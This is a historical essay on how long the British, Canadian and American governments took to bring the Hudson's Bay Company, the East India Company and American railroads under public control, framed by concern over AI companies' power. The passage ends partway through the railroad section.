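# How Long States Have Taken to Reclaim Power from Private Companies, and What AI Changes

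## What it means for a state to take back power, and how the delay is measured

Public reclamation is the process by which a state takes control of a power that a private company holds and that states normally keep for themselves. European monarchs chartered trading companies that later governed colonies and deployed armies. American railroads set the terms on which farmers could reach a market, and private bankers have done the work of central banks. In the best-known cases, a government eventually won control, after months in some and about a century in others.

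The length of that wait is a practical question again. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025), a study of how states and AI companies strengthen or weaken each other, cites scholars who say the big technology firms already have "quasi-sovereign power". If AI packed decades of technical change into a few years, a government that waited as long as earlier ones did might no longer be able to act. Whether that fear is reasonable depends partly on how long the earlier waits were, and those lengths vary a good deal with the start and end dates used.

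### Power that a state normally holds

Quasi-sovereign power is power that a state normally holds but a private body has instead, such as taxing, making war, setting the terms of essential services, or rescuing the currency. What a state "normally" holds is debatable, and Singh and Reuel set out some of the usual answers. Max Weber defined state power as a monopoly on the legitimate use of force, Charles Tilly tied it to war, and Robert Rotberg measured it by how well a state delivers public goods such as security and health care. Which companies count as quasi-sovereign depends on the definition. A trading company with its own soldiers breaks Weber's monopoly on force, while a railroad doesn't, though it might well count under Rotberg's test if a country can't feed itself without it.

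A company has quasi-sovereign power when it makes decisions that would otherwise belong to officials, and the people bound by those decisions have, in practice, nobody above the company to turn to, whatever the law says. Ordinary market power is more limited. A dominant company can charge too much, leaving its customers to pay, go without or look for a substitute, but the state can still tax, sue or regulate it like any other firm. Lobbying also falls short of quasi-sovereign power because officials still make the decision, and a minister can decide against a company even after it has got its way for twenty years.

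The border between influencing a state and taking its power is blurry. Singh and Reuel cite Coroado, who doubts that the technology giants will replace states, because economic power does not necessarily aim at political power and may be unable to replace it. Coroado adds that enough wealth may still allow a firm to "capture, subdue or, at times, ignore" political power. A firm that can safely ignore the state has taken power from it, while a firm that has captured its regulator is a borderline case. Singh and Reuel put lobbying in the same category as defying government orders or moving abroad to escape them. That category suits a survey of all the ways a company can weaken a state, but it is too broad for measuring a delay, because nearly every large firm lobbies and would have to be counted.

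The Hudson's Bay Company, an English fur-trading firm, held quasi-sovereign power, at least on paper. In its royal charter of 2 May 1670, Charles II made it "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the lands around Hudson Bay, which he named Rupert's Land after his cousin. *The HBC Charter Comes Home*, published by Canada's History, puts the territory at 40 per cent of what is now Canada. The company could make laws and keep the fines, and its governors could try anyone living under them in civil and criminal cases. It could send warships to its forts and make peace or war with any people who were not Christians. It could also arrest English subjects who sailed into the bay without its permission and ship them home. A monopoly on the beaver trade alone would not have given it these powers. In return, the king asked for two elks and two black beavers a year, payable only when he or his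 heirs visited. The company's power was only quasi-sovereign because Charles reserved the "Sovereign Dominion" for the Crown.

A company-state was a chartered trading company that also had armies, courts and the right to tax. The largest was the East India Company, which ruled one-fifth of the world by 1800. The Hudson's Bay Company was a much weaker example. Taylor (1985) describes its "shadowy rule" in *Treaty Research Report*, a history for the Canadian government.

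### What reclamation covers, and why the word can mislead

A state can control such power by regulating the company, which stays in private hands but makes its decisions under public rules. It can break the company up so that no single piece holds that power. It can seize the company, with or without compensation, or buy by agreement either the whole firm or only the powers it wants. Governments combine these methods and often try the milder ones first. Singh and Reuel's list of measures states could use on AI companies today covers much of the same range, including compulsory audits, fines, antitrust suits, government-run data centres and cutting a firm off from a state-backed electricity grid.

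They also insist that states add to companies' power. Governments subsidise companies, shield them from antitrust law and promote them as national champions. Royal charters were an early form of this support. One part of a state may be increasing a company's power while another tries to limit it.

A state that "reclaims" power from a company often never held that power before. The East India Company got its right to collect taxes in Bengal from the Mughal emperor in 1765, and no English monarch had ever held it. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, examined the records of 16,740 company meetings and found that the directors moved from treating their authority as a privilege on loan from Crown and Parliament to treating it as their own right. In 1773 Parliament presented its new claim over Bengal as an existing right when it resolved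 that the company's military and civil powers "of right belong to the State".

"Reclaim" is also an awkward word for the older cases. Blumlo, in *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, summarises the view of the political scientists Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman that rulers created company-states before anyone had divided public from private. On that view, these firms were neither private merchants nor arms of a state, and a government that later took over their powers was also deciding, more or less for the first time, which powers were public. The word is still a useful label for the outcome, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the state already had a right to those powers.

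### Timing the delay

A state has effective control when it can make the company obey in practice, not just on paper. The total lag runs from when the company gains quasi-sovereign power to when the state gains effective control. The time to the first statute is the part of the lag before a legislature first passes a law to bring the power under control, and the time to effective control is the part after it. If a company gains its power in year 0, the first statute passes in year 20 and the company starts to obey in year 50, the time to the first statute is 20 years, the time to effective control is 30 years, and the total lag is 50 years.

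Years without a law suggest that the legislature could not or would not act, while a law that fails to restrain the company for years suggests weak regulators, hostile courts or good company lawyers. Faster legislation would not have shortened the 30 years in the example.

Response time runs from a trigger, the event (a famine, a panic, a court ruling, a war) that directly preceded state action, to the statute or order that responded to it. A company can have several triggers, each with its own response time, but only one total lag. The two measures can differ greatly for the same company, since a legislature that tolerated it for eighty years may pass an Act within months of a crash. Looking only at response times would therefore make states seem quick. Choosing the trigger also takes judgement, because it is much easier to see afterwards which event led to a law, and scandals that led to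 no state action do not count as triggers.

### The Hudson's Bay Company: one case, many answers

The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its powers by selling them. The British North America Act of 1867, which created the Dominion of Canada, provided for the later admission of Rupert's Land, and the Canadian Parliament asked for the territory in its first session. The resolutions in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory* record the steps that followed. On 23 April 1868 the Colonial Secretary wrote that the Queen was willing, but that her advisers thought the charter prevented the powers of government from passing to Canada without an Act of the British Parliament. It passed one on 31 July, ninety-nine days later. Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, then went to London to negotiate, and they had terms by the end of March 1869.

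Canada paid the company £300,000. The company kept its trading posts and some land around them, and it went on trading, free of any special tax. For fifty years it could also claim up to a twentieth of the land that the government opened to settlers in the Fertile Belt, between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River. The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869, Queen Victoria accepted it on 22 June 1870, and the transfer took effect on 15 July, according to the Order in Council reproduced by the Department of Justice Canada.

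No scandal forced the sale. A parliamentary committee had examined the company in 1857 and left the company in place, in the same year that a rebellion in India began the end of the East India Company's rule there. By 1868, the new country of Canada wanted the land and the owners were willing to sell it for a price. The case therefore has no trigger in the sense above, and no response time, unless one counts the founding of Canada. Manitoba Museum attributes the delay between signature and transfer to political disruption at Red River, the settlement around present-day Winnipeg, where Métis residents under Louis Riel were resisting the takeover.

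The Hudson's Bay Company received its charter in 1670, but the royal grant gave it only weak power, and for a century and a half rival traders ignored its monopoly when they could. It arguably came to dominate the region in 1821, when it merged with its great rival, the North West Company, and its sphere expanded into the North-Western Territory beyond Rupert's Land. For Canada, the delay can hardly be counted from before 1867, because the Dominion did not yet exist. The end date is equally open to interpretation, so the table gives the lag in calendar years for each pairing of start and end dates.

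| End date | From the charter, 1670 | From the merger, 1821 | From the founding of Canada, 1867 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Act allowing the surrender, 1868 | 198 | 47 | 1 |
| Company signs the deed, 1869 | 199 | 48 | 2 |
| Transfer takes effect, 1870 | 200 | 49 | 3 |
| Mounted police march west, 1874 | 204 | 53 | 7 |
| Seventh treaty with Indigenous nations, 1877 | 207 | 56 | 10 |

The length of the delay depends far more on the start date than on the end date. Moving the end from 1868 to 1877 adds nine years, while moving the start from 1670 to 1821 removes 151. Total lag runs from when the company gained the power, and power on paper is a poor proxy for that, so 1821 seems the better choice. It makes the delay about half a century rather than two centuries. A historian studying legal title could reasonably keep 1670, but that is a different question. The same rule should apply to every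 company, because a lag counted from a charter isn't comparable to one counted from a conquest.

The last two rows are included because the 1870 handover brought very little government to the territory. *The Qu'Appelle Treaty, or Number Four*, by Morris, the lieutenant-governor who negotiated for Canada, quotes an official report of 1871 that law and order were "wholly unknown in the region of the Saskatchewan". A small police force reached the edge of the territory in the autumn of 1873 and set out across it the next summer. The date of effective control therefore depends on whether the state is supposed to be controlling the company or the territory. By the definition above, the state controlled the company in 1870, since the company had sold willingly and was not defying anyone. Control over the territory took several more years.

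The people who lived there disputed that the company had anything to sell. At the treaty talks of 1874, Taylor writes, a Saulteaux spokesman known as The Gambler spoke of the company as though it were the supreme power in the country, and accused it of stealing the land. Another speaker, Pasqua, said of the £300,000, "We want that money." Morris's position was that the land belonged to the Queen, who had paid the company for whatever rights it had. Parliament had also avoided admitting that the charter's grant was valid. In the Act, reproduced in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land Act, 1868*, the company surrenders powers "granted or purported to be granted" by the charter. Canada was buying out a claim to govern that Canada itself had never held and that many of the people governed had never accepted.

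### Two limits of the method

The delay ends when the company obeys the state in practice, which can be long after a law is passed. In Srivastava's account of the East India Company, Parliament legislated for stricter oversight in 1773, but the company kept a majority on the governor-general's council. Parliament forbade schemes of conquest in 1784, but the governor-general went on making war. Ending the measurement at either Act would shorten the delay by most of a century. Better evidence of control is an order that the company disliked but carried out, or a penalty that it paid and that changed its conduct. Such evidence is patchy, so the date of effective control is a judgement, accurate to within a few years at best, and the delay shouldn't be quoted to the month.

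The other limit, which is harder to correct, is that the famous cases are famous partly because the state won. Srivastava notes that historians of early sovereignty no longer regard the state's victory as inevitable, and a company that kept its power, or lost it to bankruptcy or a foreign army, is missing from a list of reclamations. Suppose ten companies gained such power in the same year, and a century later states had taken it back from four of them, after 40 years each. A history of those four would give a delay of 40 years, but the delay for the typical company among the ten would be more than 100 years, with no known end. Any company whose power is unreclaimed today belongs with the other six, because its delay has no end date yet.

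Selection also works in the opposite direction. When a government checks a company early, before the company has courts, soldiers or a hold on the currency, historians have very little to write about, so the quickest successes are missing too. There are too few cases to tell which omission is larger. A famine or a crash also probably gets a case retold more often than a land sale does, which would make crises look more necessary to state action than they were.

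## The East India Company, 1757 to 1874

The East India Company ruled millions of people using powers similar to those the Hudson's Bay Company held mostly on paper. Its charters let it make war and peace with non-Christian peoples from 1661 and mint coins from 1677, but until the 1750s it was mostly a trading business with fortified posts around the Indian coast. It became a government in Bengal between 1757 and 1765, so the delay in reclaiming its power starts then, not with its first charter in 1600. Ilbert (1922), in *The Government of India*, follows Parliament's response statute by statute. He had been the law member of the colonial government, and he is more dependable on who could give orders to whom than on how Indians were affected.

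### From Plassey to the taxes of Bengal

In 1756 Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, attacked the company's fort at Calcutta. The company's forces under Robert Clive retook the town in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey on 23 June. From then on the company decided who would be nawab, and its staff grew rich on the resulting presents. A Commons committee later counted £5,940,987 in gifts from Bengal's princes and others between 1757 and 1766, excluding Clive's own reward for Plassey. The Crown did not try to take control of the conquests. Its charter of 1758 let the company keep whatever its own forces plundered and return or dispose of conquered land by treaty.

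The bigger step came after another victory, at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, Bengal's nominal overlord, granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. According to Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, the company began to tax ten million people, twice the population of England.

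Clive wanted the company to rule without being called the ruler. The company took the revenue and paid for the army, while a puppet nawab remained responsible for criminal justice and Indian officials collected the revenue until 1772. The people responsible for law and order therefore no longer had the money or soldiers to maintain it. Ilbert explains that the arrangement also let company officials claim to be acting for the emperor when British law was inconvenient, although the emperor had little real authority by then.

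### Parliament takes a share

The grant caused a boom in London. Shareholders overrode the directors and raised the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12.5 per cent in 1767. Company men were coming home with enormous fortunes, and there were ugly rumours about how they had made them. Some politicians asked whether a trading company could acquire territory for itself, and Lord Chatham, who led the government, held that Bengal belonged to the Crown. On 25 November 1766 the Commons voted to inquire into the Company.

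The inquiry ended with Acts of 1767 that let the company keep its territory and revenues for two years in return for paying the Exchequer £400,000 a year. Parliament also capped the dividend at 10 per cent. In 1769 it extended the deal for five years and let the dividend rise back to 12.5 per cent. The state had settled its claim to Bengal for money without gaining any say in how the company governed, and it now had a reason to want the payments to continue.

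Both sides wrongly assumed that the company was making huge profits. It owed more than £6 million, kept an army of about 30,000 men, and paid roughly £1 million a year to the emperor, the nawab and other notables. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, beat its forces in the south and dictated the peace. Famine struck Bengal in 1770, but the directors went on declaring dividends of 12 and 12.5 per cent.

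The company ran out of money in 1772. On 8 June Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in its stock, disappeared from his office, leaving debts of £550,000. The resulting bank failures spread across Britain and into Europe, the historian William Dalrymple writes in a 2026 essay, reprinted by DT Next, that compares the company with today's technology firms. In July the directors admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of the payments due over the next three months. In August their chairman told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least a million pounds could save the company.

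### The loan and the Regulating Act

North used the loan to impose conditions on the company. In 1773 Parliament lent the company £1.4 million at 4 per cent (Srivastava gives £1.5 million) and suspended the company's yearly payment of £400,000 until the loan was repaid. In return, Parliament limited the dividend to 6 per cent and made the directors send their accounts to the Treasury every six months.

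The second law of that year, the Regulating Act, named a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors to run Bengal for five years. Only the king could dismiss them, and only if the directors asked him to. The Crown would choose the judges of a new supreme court at Calcutta, which could hear complaints against the company's staff. Officials could no longer accept presents, and the directors had to give ministers copies of their correspondence from India on revenue, war and government. The company kept its monopoly, its territory and its right to give the governor-general orders, and after the five years it would choose the governor-general and council itself. The law's formal title was *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations For The Better Management* of the company's affairs. In its preamble, Parliament said the powers in the charters had failed to prevent abuses, "to the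 manifest injury of the public credit".

To help the company earn the money back, Parliament also passed the Tea Act, which let it ship its unsold tea straight to America. The tea thrown into Boston harbour that December was the company's, but Dalrymple's claim that the Act cost Britain thirteen colonies attributes a lot to one statute.

The Regulating Act worked badly. Only one of the governor-general's four councillors, Barwell, was an experienced company man. The other three came out from England and outvoted Hastings for two years. Srivastava writes that the company held a majority on the council, but the names in Ilbert suggest that it was in the minority, at least at first. Parliament had also failed to say whether the council or the court had final authority. In one dispute, the council sent soldiers to drive off the sheriff's men when they tried to serve a writ on a landowner, and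 the authorities in London did not object. In 1781 Parliament settled most of these quarrels in the council's favour.

The worst failure came in 1782, nine years after the Regulating Act, when the Commons called for Hastings's recall and the company refused. The directors agreed to it at first, but the shareholders overruled them, and by October the directors had also changed their minds, arguing that he was too useful to lose during a war.

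### Fox fails and Pitt succeeds

In 1783 Charles James Fox, who shared power with North in a coalition government, introduced a bill to replace the company's directors and shareholders' court with seven commissioners, named in the bill and almost irremovable for four years. They would have administered India's territories, revenues and commerce, with the power to hire and fire everyone in the company's service. The directors protested that the bill would seize their property and leave them to trade at their own risk without any control over the trade.

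Fox's India Bill passed the Commons by large majorities. Its opponents, including William Pitt, attacked it as a scheme to hand every job in India to Fox and his friends. George III then intervened directly to have the Lords defeat it, which left the Company's powers unchanged, and he dismissed the government.

Pitt took office and won the election of 1784. His India Act did much of what he had denounced, but it left the company its trade and its patronage, meaning the right to appoint people to posts in India. The act created a Board of Control of six commissioners, two of them senior ministers. The board could read all the company's papers, alter the directors' dispatches on government, war and revenue, and send its own orders if the directors delayed. It could also send secret orders through a committee of at most three directors, who were not to tell the others. Because of what the shareholders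 had done for Hastings, they lost the power to reverse any decision the board had approved. The directors still chose the governor-general, but the Crown could now recall him.

The board used its powers against the company within four years. In 1788 it sent four royal regiments to India and charged their cost to Indian revenues. The directors objected that under an Act of 1781 the company had to pay only for troops it had requested. Pitt answered with a new Act confirming the board's power, and the directors got a limit on the number of troops as a concession.

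### The trial of Hastings and the company's own claim to rule

Hastings left India in February 1785. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament who had once defended the company, opened an impeachment inquiry the next year. The trial began before the House of Lords in February 1788 and ended seven years later in Hastings's acquittal. It did not take away any of the legal powers that Pitt's Act had left the company.

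Hastings's trial put the question of who ruled India before the British public. Burke read out Hastings's argument that the company's rights over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any Act of Parliament. Burke replied that Parliament had never handed over absolute power and that no legitimate government could do so. In his view, the company was sovereign over the territories it ruled but subordinate to the state that had sent it there.

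Srivastava thinks this kind of claim, and not just misrule, prompted the state to act. The evidence is a change in the directors' language. They defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when a rival company threatened them in 1698, but only their rights by 1773. Srivastava also counted how often directors' meetings dealt with the company's sovereign rights in each year from 1750 to 1775. The count jumps around peace settlements with the French and Dutch companies and again after the grant of the diwani, and it is highest in 1773.

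One explanation is that making peace forces a body to state what it rules and by what right. After enough treaties, the company came to believe that it ruled in its own right. British politicians had long tolerated overlapping authorities in Asia, but they would not accept a second sovereign with its head office in London. They turned to Jean Bodin's doctrine, by then two centuries old, that sharing sovereignty destroys it.

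I find the order of events awkward for the strongest version of this.

Talk of rights peaked in 1773, when Parliament was already legislating, so the directors may have been reacting to the state as much as provoking it, though they still rested part of their case on the charter. The need for money better explains the timing, since North acted once the company had to ask for a loan. The argument that talk of rights provoked the state fits the 1780s more closely, when the quarrel was over whether Parliament could remove the company's governor-general in Bengal.

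### Twenty years at a time

The company held its privileges for fixed terms. If Parliament did nothing, the privileges lapsed, so the directors had to ask for renewal, and ministers could set conditions. Under an open-ended grant, privileges continue unless reformers find a majority to change them. The early terms were short, at two years in 1767 and five in 1769. An Act of 1781 secured the company's privileges until at least 1794, and the renewals of 1793, 1813 and 1833 ran for twenty years each.

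An end date did not guarantee a serious review. Parliament renewed the company's monopoly in 1793 with few changes. Britain had just gone to war with France, Pitt's ally Henry Dundas dominated the Board of Control, and India's finances looked tolerable. The company promised to pay the Exchequer £500,000 a year from surplus revenue, but the surplus never appeared.

The review of 1813 was much tougher. Lord Wellesley's annexations as governor-general, between 1798 and 1805, had put the company back in financial trouble, and a Commons committee spent four years examining its affairs. Napoleon had closed Europe's ports, and British merchants wanted access to India's instead. At the end of 1811 the minister in charge told the directors that he would not recommend renewal unless they let private traders in. They replied that they needed trading profits to pay for government, but they had kept their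 accounts so badly that nobody could tell whether they made any profit except on tea. Parliament opened the India trade to all British subjects. The company kept its monopoly of tea and of trade with China, and it continued to govern its territories for another twenty years, "without prejudice to the undoubted sovereignty of the Crown".

In 1833 the Whig government, which had just reformed Parliament, ended the company's tea and China monopolies and told it to wind up its commercial business. The company became a contractor that governed India in trust for the Crown, and it kept the right to fill administrative posts. Under UK Parliament's *Government Of India Act, 1833*, it gave up every claim to profit from the territories except its shareholders' dividend of £630,000 a year, paid from Indian revenues. Parliament could end the dividend by buying out the shareholders at £200 for every £100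 of stock.

The last charter renewal, in 1853, set no fixed term and let the company govern India until Parliament decided otherwise. It gave the Crown the power to appoint six of the company's eighteen directors, and it replaced the directors' patronage over civil service posts with open competition. The company kept the day-to-day government of India for another five years.

The charter renewals of 1813 and 1833 together ended the company's entire trade. Neither followed a famine or a crash, although the company's debts contributed in 1813. The weakness of these renewals was the long interval between them, which made Parliament review India once in a generation and gave it an excuse to neglect India in between. Ilbert finds little of importance in Parliament's Indian legislation from 1813 to 1833, and very little Indian legislation at all over the following twenty years.

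### Rebellion, Crown rule and the end of the company

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's army rebelled, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Dalrymple blames the company's insensitivity and says the war killed hundreds of thousands of people. In February 1858 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, introduced a bill to transfer the government of India to the Crown. John Stuart Mill wrote the company's defence, but the Commons backed the bill by a large majority. Palmerston then fell from office over an unrelated measure. The next government's first bill, which proposed a council partly elected by the citizens of Manchester and other large towns, failed because it was ridiculed. According to Wikiwand's *Government of India Act 1858*, the government's second bill became law on 2 August 1858, about fifteen months after the rebellion began.

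The Act gave the powers of the directors and the Board of Control to a Secretary of State, advised by a council of fifteen. The directors elected seven of the first members. The company's European troops passed into the regular army over the next few years, and its navy disbanded in 1863. The company kept its legal existence and its shareholders' claim to a dividend until it closed in 1874, by which time the state had already taken back all its powers.

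### Why it took so long

Dalrymple's main explanation is the company's lobby. He writes that about 40 per cent of members of Parliament owned its stock and about one in twenty sat on its board. The second figure can't be right for any single date, because one in twenty of the 558 members of the Commons is about 28 and the company had only twenty-four directors, so the first should be treated with some caution too. Shareholding also explains less than these figures suggest, because the Acts of 1773 passed by enormous majorities, and in 1783 the Commons passed a bill that would have taken away most of the company's power, which the king and the Lords then stopped. The company's friends probably had more influence on what the laws contained than on whether they passed. In 1773 North dropped the question of who owned Bengal and left the monopoly alone, and that year an investigation of Clive's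 fortune ended without punishment.

The state also depended on the company's money. In the 1650s Oliver Cromwell borrowed £50,000 of the company's compensation from the Dutch. An older edition of Ilbert's *Government of India* treats this as the forerunner of a habit among governments of demanding loans in return for the company's privileges. By 1772 public credit rested partly on the company's stock, so the company's collapse would have hurt lenders with no connection to India. After the bailout the Treasury was also its creditor. A government in that position can impose conditions, as North did, but it will hesitate to do anything that frightens the shareholders. Ministers also had their own reason to protect the company's monopoly, because Bengal's revenue reached Britain through it.

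Distance was the third obstacle, and it hampered the directors as much as the ministers. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, long enough for a war to start and finish. In 1776 Hastings, outvoted on his own council, authorised his agents in London to offer his resignation. The directors accepted it and began to arrange a successor. By the time the news reached India, a death on the council had given Hastings a majority, so he withdrew the offer and stayed another eight years. Even after Pitt's Act, the directors told him that they could not work out from London what many posts in India were worth, and left him to decide which to cut.

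### Eighty-five years or two decades

By Dalrymple's count, Parliament took 85 years to regain control of the company, from the Regulating Act of 1773 to Crown rule in 1858. That count starts with Parliament's first big intervention, so it leaves out the earlier years when the company ruled Bengal and Parliament mostly took a share of the money. The table counts from three possible start dates to three possible end dates.

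| State gains control | From Plassey, 1757 | From the diwani, 1765 | From the Regulating Act, 1773 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt's India Act, 1784 | 27 | 19 | 11 |
| Dispute over the regiments, 1788 | 31 | 23 | 15 |
| Crown rule, 1858 | 101 | 93 | 85 |

The case for the earlier end dates is strong. Ilbert writes that Pitt's Act made the directors subordinate to a minister of the Crown, and that the system stayed substantially in force until 1858. An 1856 gazetteer reproduced by The Victorian Web describes the board's president as a cabinet member who was the Secretary of State for India "under another name". On that view, the Act of 1858 mainly formalized the government's control by ending the governing role of directors who had taken its orders for seventy years. The 1788 dispute over the regiments also meets the test of effective control, since the directors fought an order, lost, and had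 to accept the result.

One objection is that the directors still had some power. Chandra, in a thesis on the relations between the directors and the board, calls the system a "dyarchy", two bodies with overlapping jurisdiction. Until 1853 the directors filled most of the posts in India, which gave them a good deal of influence over what officials did. They could also draft the dispatches and argue with the board.

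The wars that followed the ban on conquest in Pitt's Act do little to show that the company defied the state. The intervention at Delhi that Srivastava cites against Hastings dates from June 1784, before the Act passed, and Hastings left India about as soon as a copy could have reached him. Wellesley's annexations are better evidence of disobedience, but by his time governors-general were Parliament's men more than the company's. Lord Cornwallis would not take the post in 1786 until Parliament gave it more powers. Wellesley's wars therefore show ministers failing to control a distant official.

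The British state took about two decades to gain effective control over the company in Bengal, from 1765 to somewhere between 1784 and 1788. Dalrymple's figure instead measures how long Parliament took to remove the company from government after it first intervened. For anyone who thinks the company was never really under control while it drew its dividend from Indian taxes, 1858 is a reasonable end date, but the count should still start in 1765, which gives 93 years.

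### What the delay cost in Bengal

The famine of 1770 happened within even the shorter delay. Ilbert says it killed more than a third of Bengal's people, and Dalrymple says perhaps a fifth. Population estimates also vary. Srivastava says the company taxed ten million people in 1765, while Clive told Parliament in 1769 that it had twenty million subjects. These figures imply between two million and about seven million deaths.

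Dalrymple says that the company's negligence made the famine worse. It is hard to know whether a government answerable to Parliament would have saved many of the people who died, because Parliament had looked into the company's affairs three years before the famine and had asked for £400,000 a year. Parliament passed a law in 1773, after the company ran out of cash in London. The famine contributed to that shortage but did not itself prompt the law.

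Crown rule changed who governed India more than it changed who paid for its government. Dalrymple, who admires how the Victorian state tamed the company, concedes that the economic exploitation of India continued much as before. By the 1860s, after the company had lost power, opium and other narcotics still brought in roughly a sixth of British India's revenue. Indian taxpayers had paid the Board of Control's costs since 1793 and the shareholders' dividend since 1833. The *Government of India Act* of 1858 also made them pay the salary of the new Secretary of State in London.

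## American railroads, 1862 to 1920

Unlike the East India Company, which ruled Bengal with an army and a grant from the Mughal emperor, American railroads drew their power from being the only practical way to get goods to market. Congress helped create that power with the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which gave two companies land and government loans to build a line to the Pacific. States and towns subsidised many other lines. The national network grew from roughly 30,000 miles of track in 1860 to 70,000 by 1873. Families who settled on the prairie because a railroad ran there were usually served by only one, and the company that owned it set the price of getting their crops to market.

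### Prices, towns and clocks

A railroad's largest costs, such as its roadbed and stations, are much the same whether it runs ten trains or fifty, and there is no obviously correct way to divide them among customers. In an essay for Kearney, Speta and colleagues' *125 Years Since the Interstate Commerce Act*, the law professor Thomas Merrill describes how managers divided them. Big shippers such as the oil and steel trusts could choose among several lines, so they paid little towards the fixed costs. A country grain elevator on a single line had no alternative, so it paid more. Many of the discounts were secret rebates, in which the railroad returned part of the published price to a favoured customer.

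A railroad could ruin a business by raising its shipping rates. In 1883, according to a historian writing in The Conversation, the Northern Pacific raised the rates it charged O.A. Dodge's lumber company in Idaho. A rival firm, reputedly owned by Northern Pacific executives and investors, could then undersell him, and Dodge could only ask whether they wanted to buy his company.

Building more lines did not reliably help. In 1886 two companies began laying parallel tracks, about two miles apart, across some 200 miles of western Kansas. After such contests, rivals usually agreed to charge the same rates and share their traffic or earnings in a "pool". Newspapers reported the pools as ordinary business news. No court would enforce the agreements, though, and the members cheated.

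The railroads also set standard time. Most towns set their clocks by the sun until 18 November 1883, when the railroads moved their timetables to a few standard zones and most of the country followed. Congress wrote the zones into law in March 1918 and had the federal railroad regulator draw the boundaries. The state took 34 years to claim this power, even though few people had fought over it.

### State laws and a national strike

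States had set freight charges long before the railroads came. In 1841, Ohio's canal officials raised the toll on New York salt to between two and four times the toll on Ohio salt (Maggor 2024, *Escaping the Periphery*). When states chartered railroads, they often kept the right to amend the charters. In the 1870s farmers organised through the Grange, a rural society founded in 1867, and pushed several legislatures to use that right. Illinois set up a board of railroad commissioners in 1871, and Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin soon did the same. Some of these "Granger laws" let commissioners set maximum rates. Under the Illinois law, charging as much for a short trip as for a longer one was evidence of unjust discrimination. Railroads faced a penalty of up to $5,000, and shippers could sue for three times the damage.

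The Supreme Court upheld the state laws in March 1877, in *Munn v. Illinois*, which concerned grain warehouses in Chicago, and in several railroad cases decided with it. The justices reasoned that a state could regulate such businesses until Congress acted, even if its rules indirectly affected trade beyond its borders.

Historians disagree about what the state laws achieved. The National Archives' guide to the federal statute, *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, calls the railroads after the Civil War "entirely unregulated" and the state commissions "ineffective, incompetent, and even corrupt". Maggor argues that governments shaped how American railroads ran far more than business historians have assumed. "Entirely unregulated" can't be right for Illinois after 1871. The criticism of the commissions is more convincing for long journeys, because a carload of grain bound for New York crossed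 several states and each commission governed only the part of the trip inside its own state.

In July 1877, four months after the Munn ruling, the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad cut wages, and its trainmen at Martinsburg, West Virginia, stopped the freight trains. The strike spread to Pittsburgh, Chicago and St. Louis, and about a hundred people died. President Rutherford Hayes sent federal troops to get the trains moving, and Congress passed no law to regulate railroads for almost ten years. The strike therefore does not count as a trigger for reclamation, since the government used force on the companies' side and left their powers intact.

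### Wabash and the Act of 1887

The Wabash company charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods from Peoria, Illinois, to New York, but 25 cents for the same class of goods from Gilman, which was 86 miles nearer. Illinois sued under its law against charging more for shorter hauls. On 25 October 1886, in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the railroad. It held that a journey from Illinois to New York was interstate commerce even on the miles inside Illinois, and that under the Constitution only Congress could regulate it. Illinois could still regulate trips within the state, such as from Cairo to Chicago. Justice Samuel Miller conceded that the language of the Court's 1877 decisions could support the state's view, but he denied that the Court had ever consciously held it.

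After the ruling, the states could not regulate this traffic, and Congress was not yet regulating it. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act 102 days later, on 4 February 1887.

The Interstate Commerce Act became law 102 days after the ruling, but Congress had begun work on it long before. Constitutional Law Reporter (2016) describes Congress as declining to regulate until the ruling forced it to, which is fair about the timing. According to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act*, the statute was the outcome of more than 150 bills over nearly twenty years. The House passed one in 1874, but the Senate did not act on it. A Senate committee reported on the railroads early in 1886, and by the end of July each chamber had passed its own bill. According to University of Groningen's *The Interstate Commerce Act*, farm groups, merchants and some railroad managers were already pressing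 for a federal law. The ruling made further delay hard to defend, and the two chambers then had to reconcile bills they had already passed, which took much less time than starting from nothing would have.

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required interstate rates to be "reasonable and just". It banned rebates, pools, and charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. Railroads had to publish their rates and give ten days' notice of an increase. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee these rules, with five members, at most three of them from one party and none with a financial interest in a railroad. Congress did not define a reasonable rate. James Ely, a legal historian writing for Kearney and colleagues, writes that Congress also never settled whether it wanted the railroads to compete or to stabilize the industry as a kind of supervised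 cartel.

### How the courts emptied the Act

The Commission could order a railroad to stop breaking the law, but if the company ignored the order, the Commission had to ask a federal court to enforce it. Judges heard the facts again and let either side bring new evidence, so a company could say very little at the Commission's hearing and save its evidence for the judge. In 1896 the Supreme Court criticised railroads for doing this, but the next year it confirmed that courts could still admit new evidence.

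The Commission lost its influence on prices through a dispute over Southern freight. Merchants in Cincinnati and Chicago had complained that railroads overcharged them for shipping goods south, and on 29 May 1894 the Commission agreed. It gave the companies until 10 July to lower their charges to set maximums, such as 86 cents per hundred pounds for first-class freight from Cincinnati to Atlanta. When the companies did nothing, the Commission sued and lost, and the case reached the Supreme Court in the spring of 1897. The Commission's lawyers argued that nobody can find a rate unreasonable without some idea of what a reasonable one would be. They said an order that merely told a railroad to be reasonable would be "a moral lecture".

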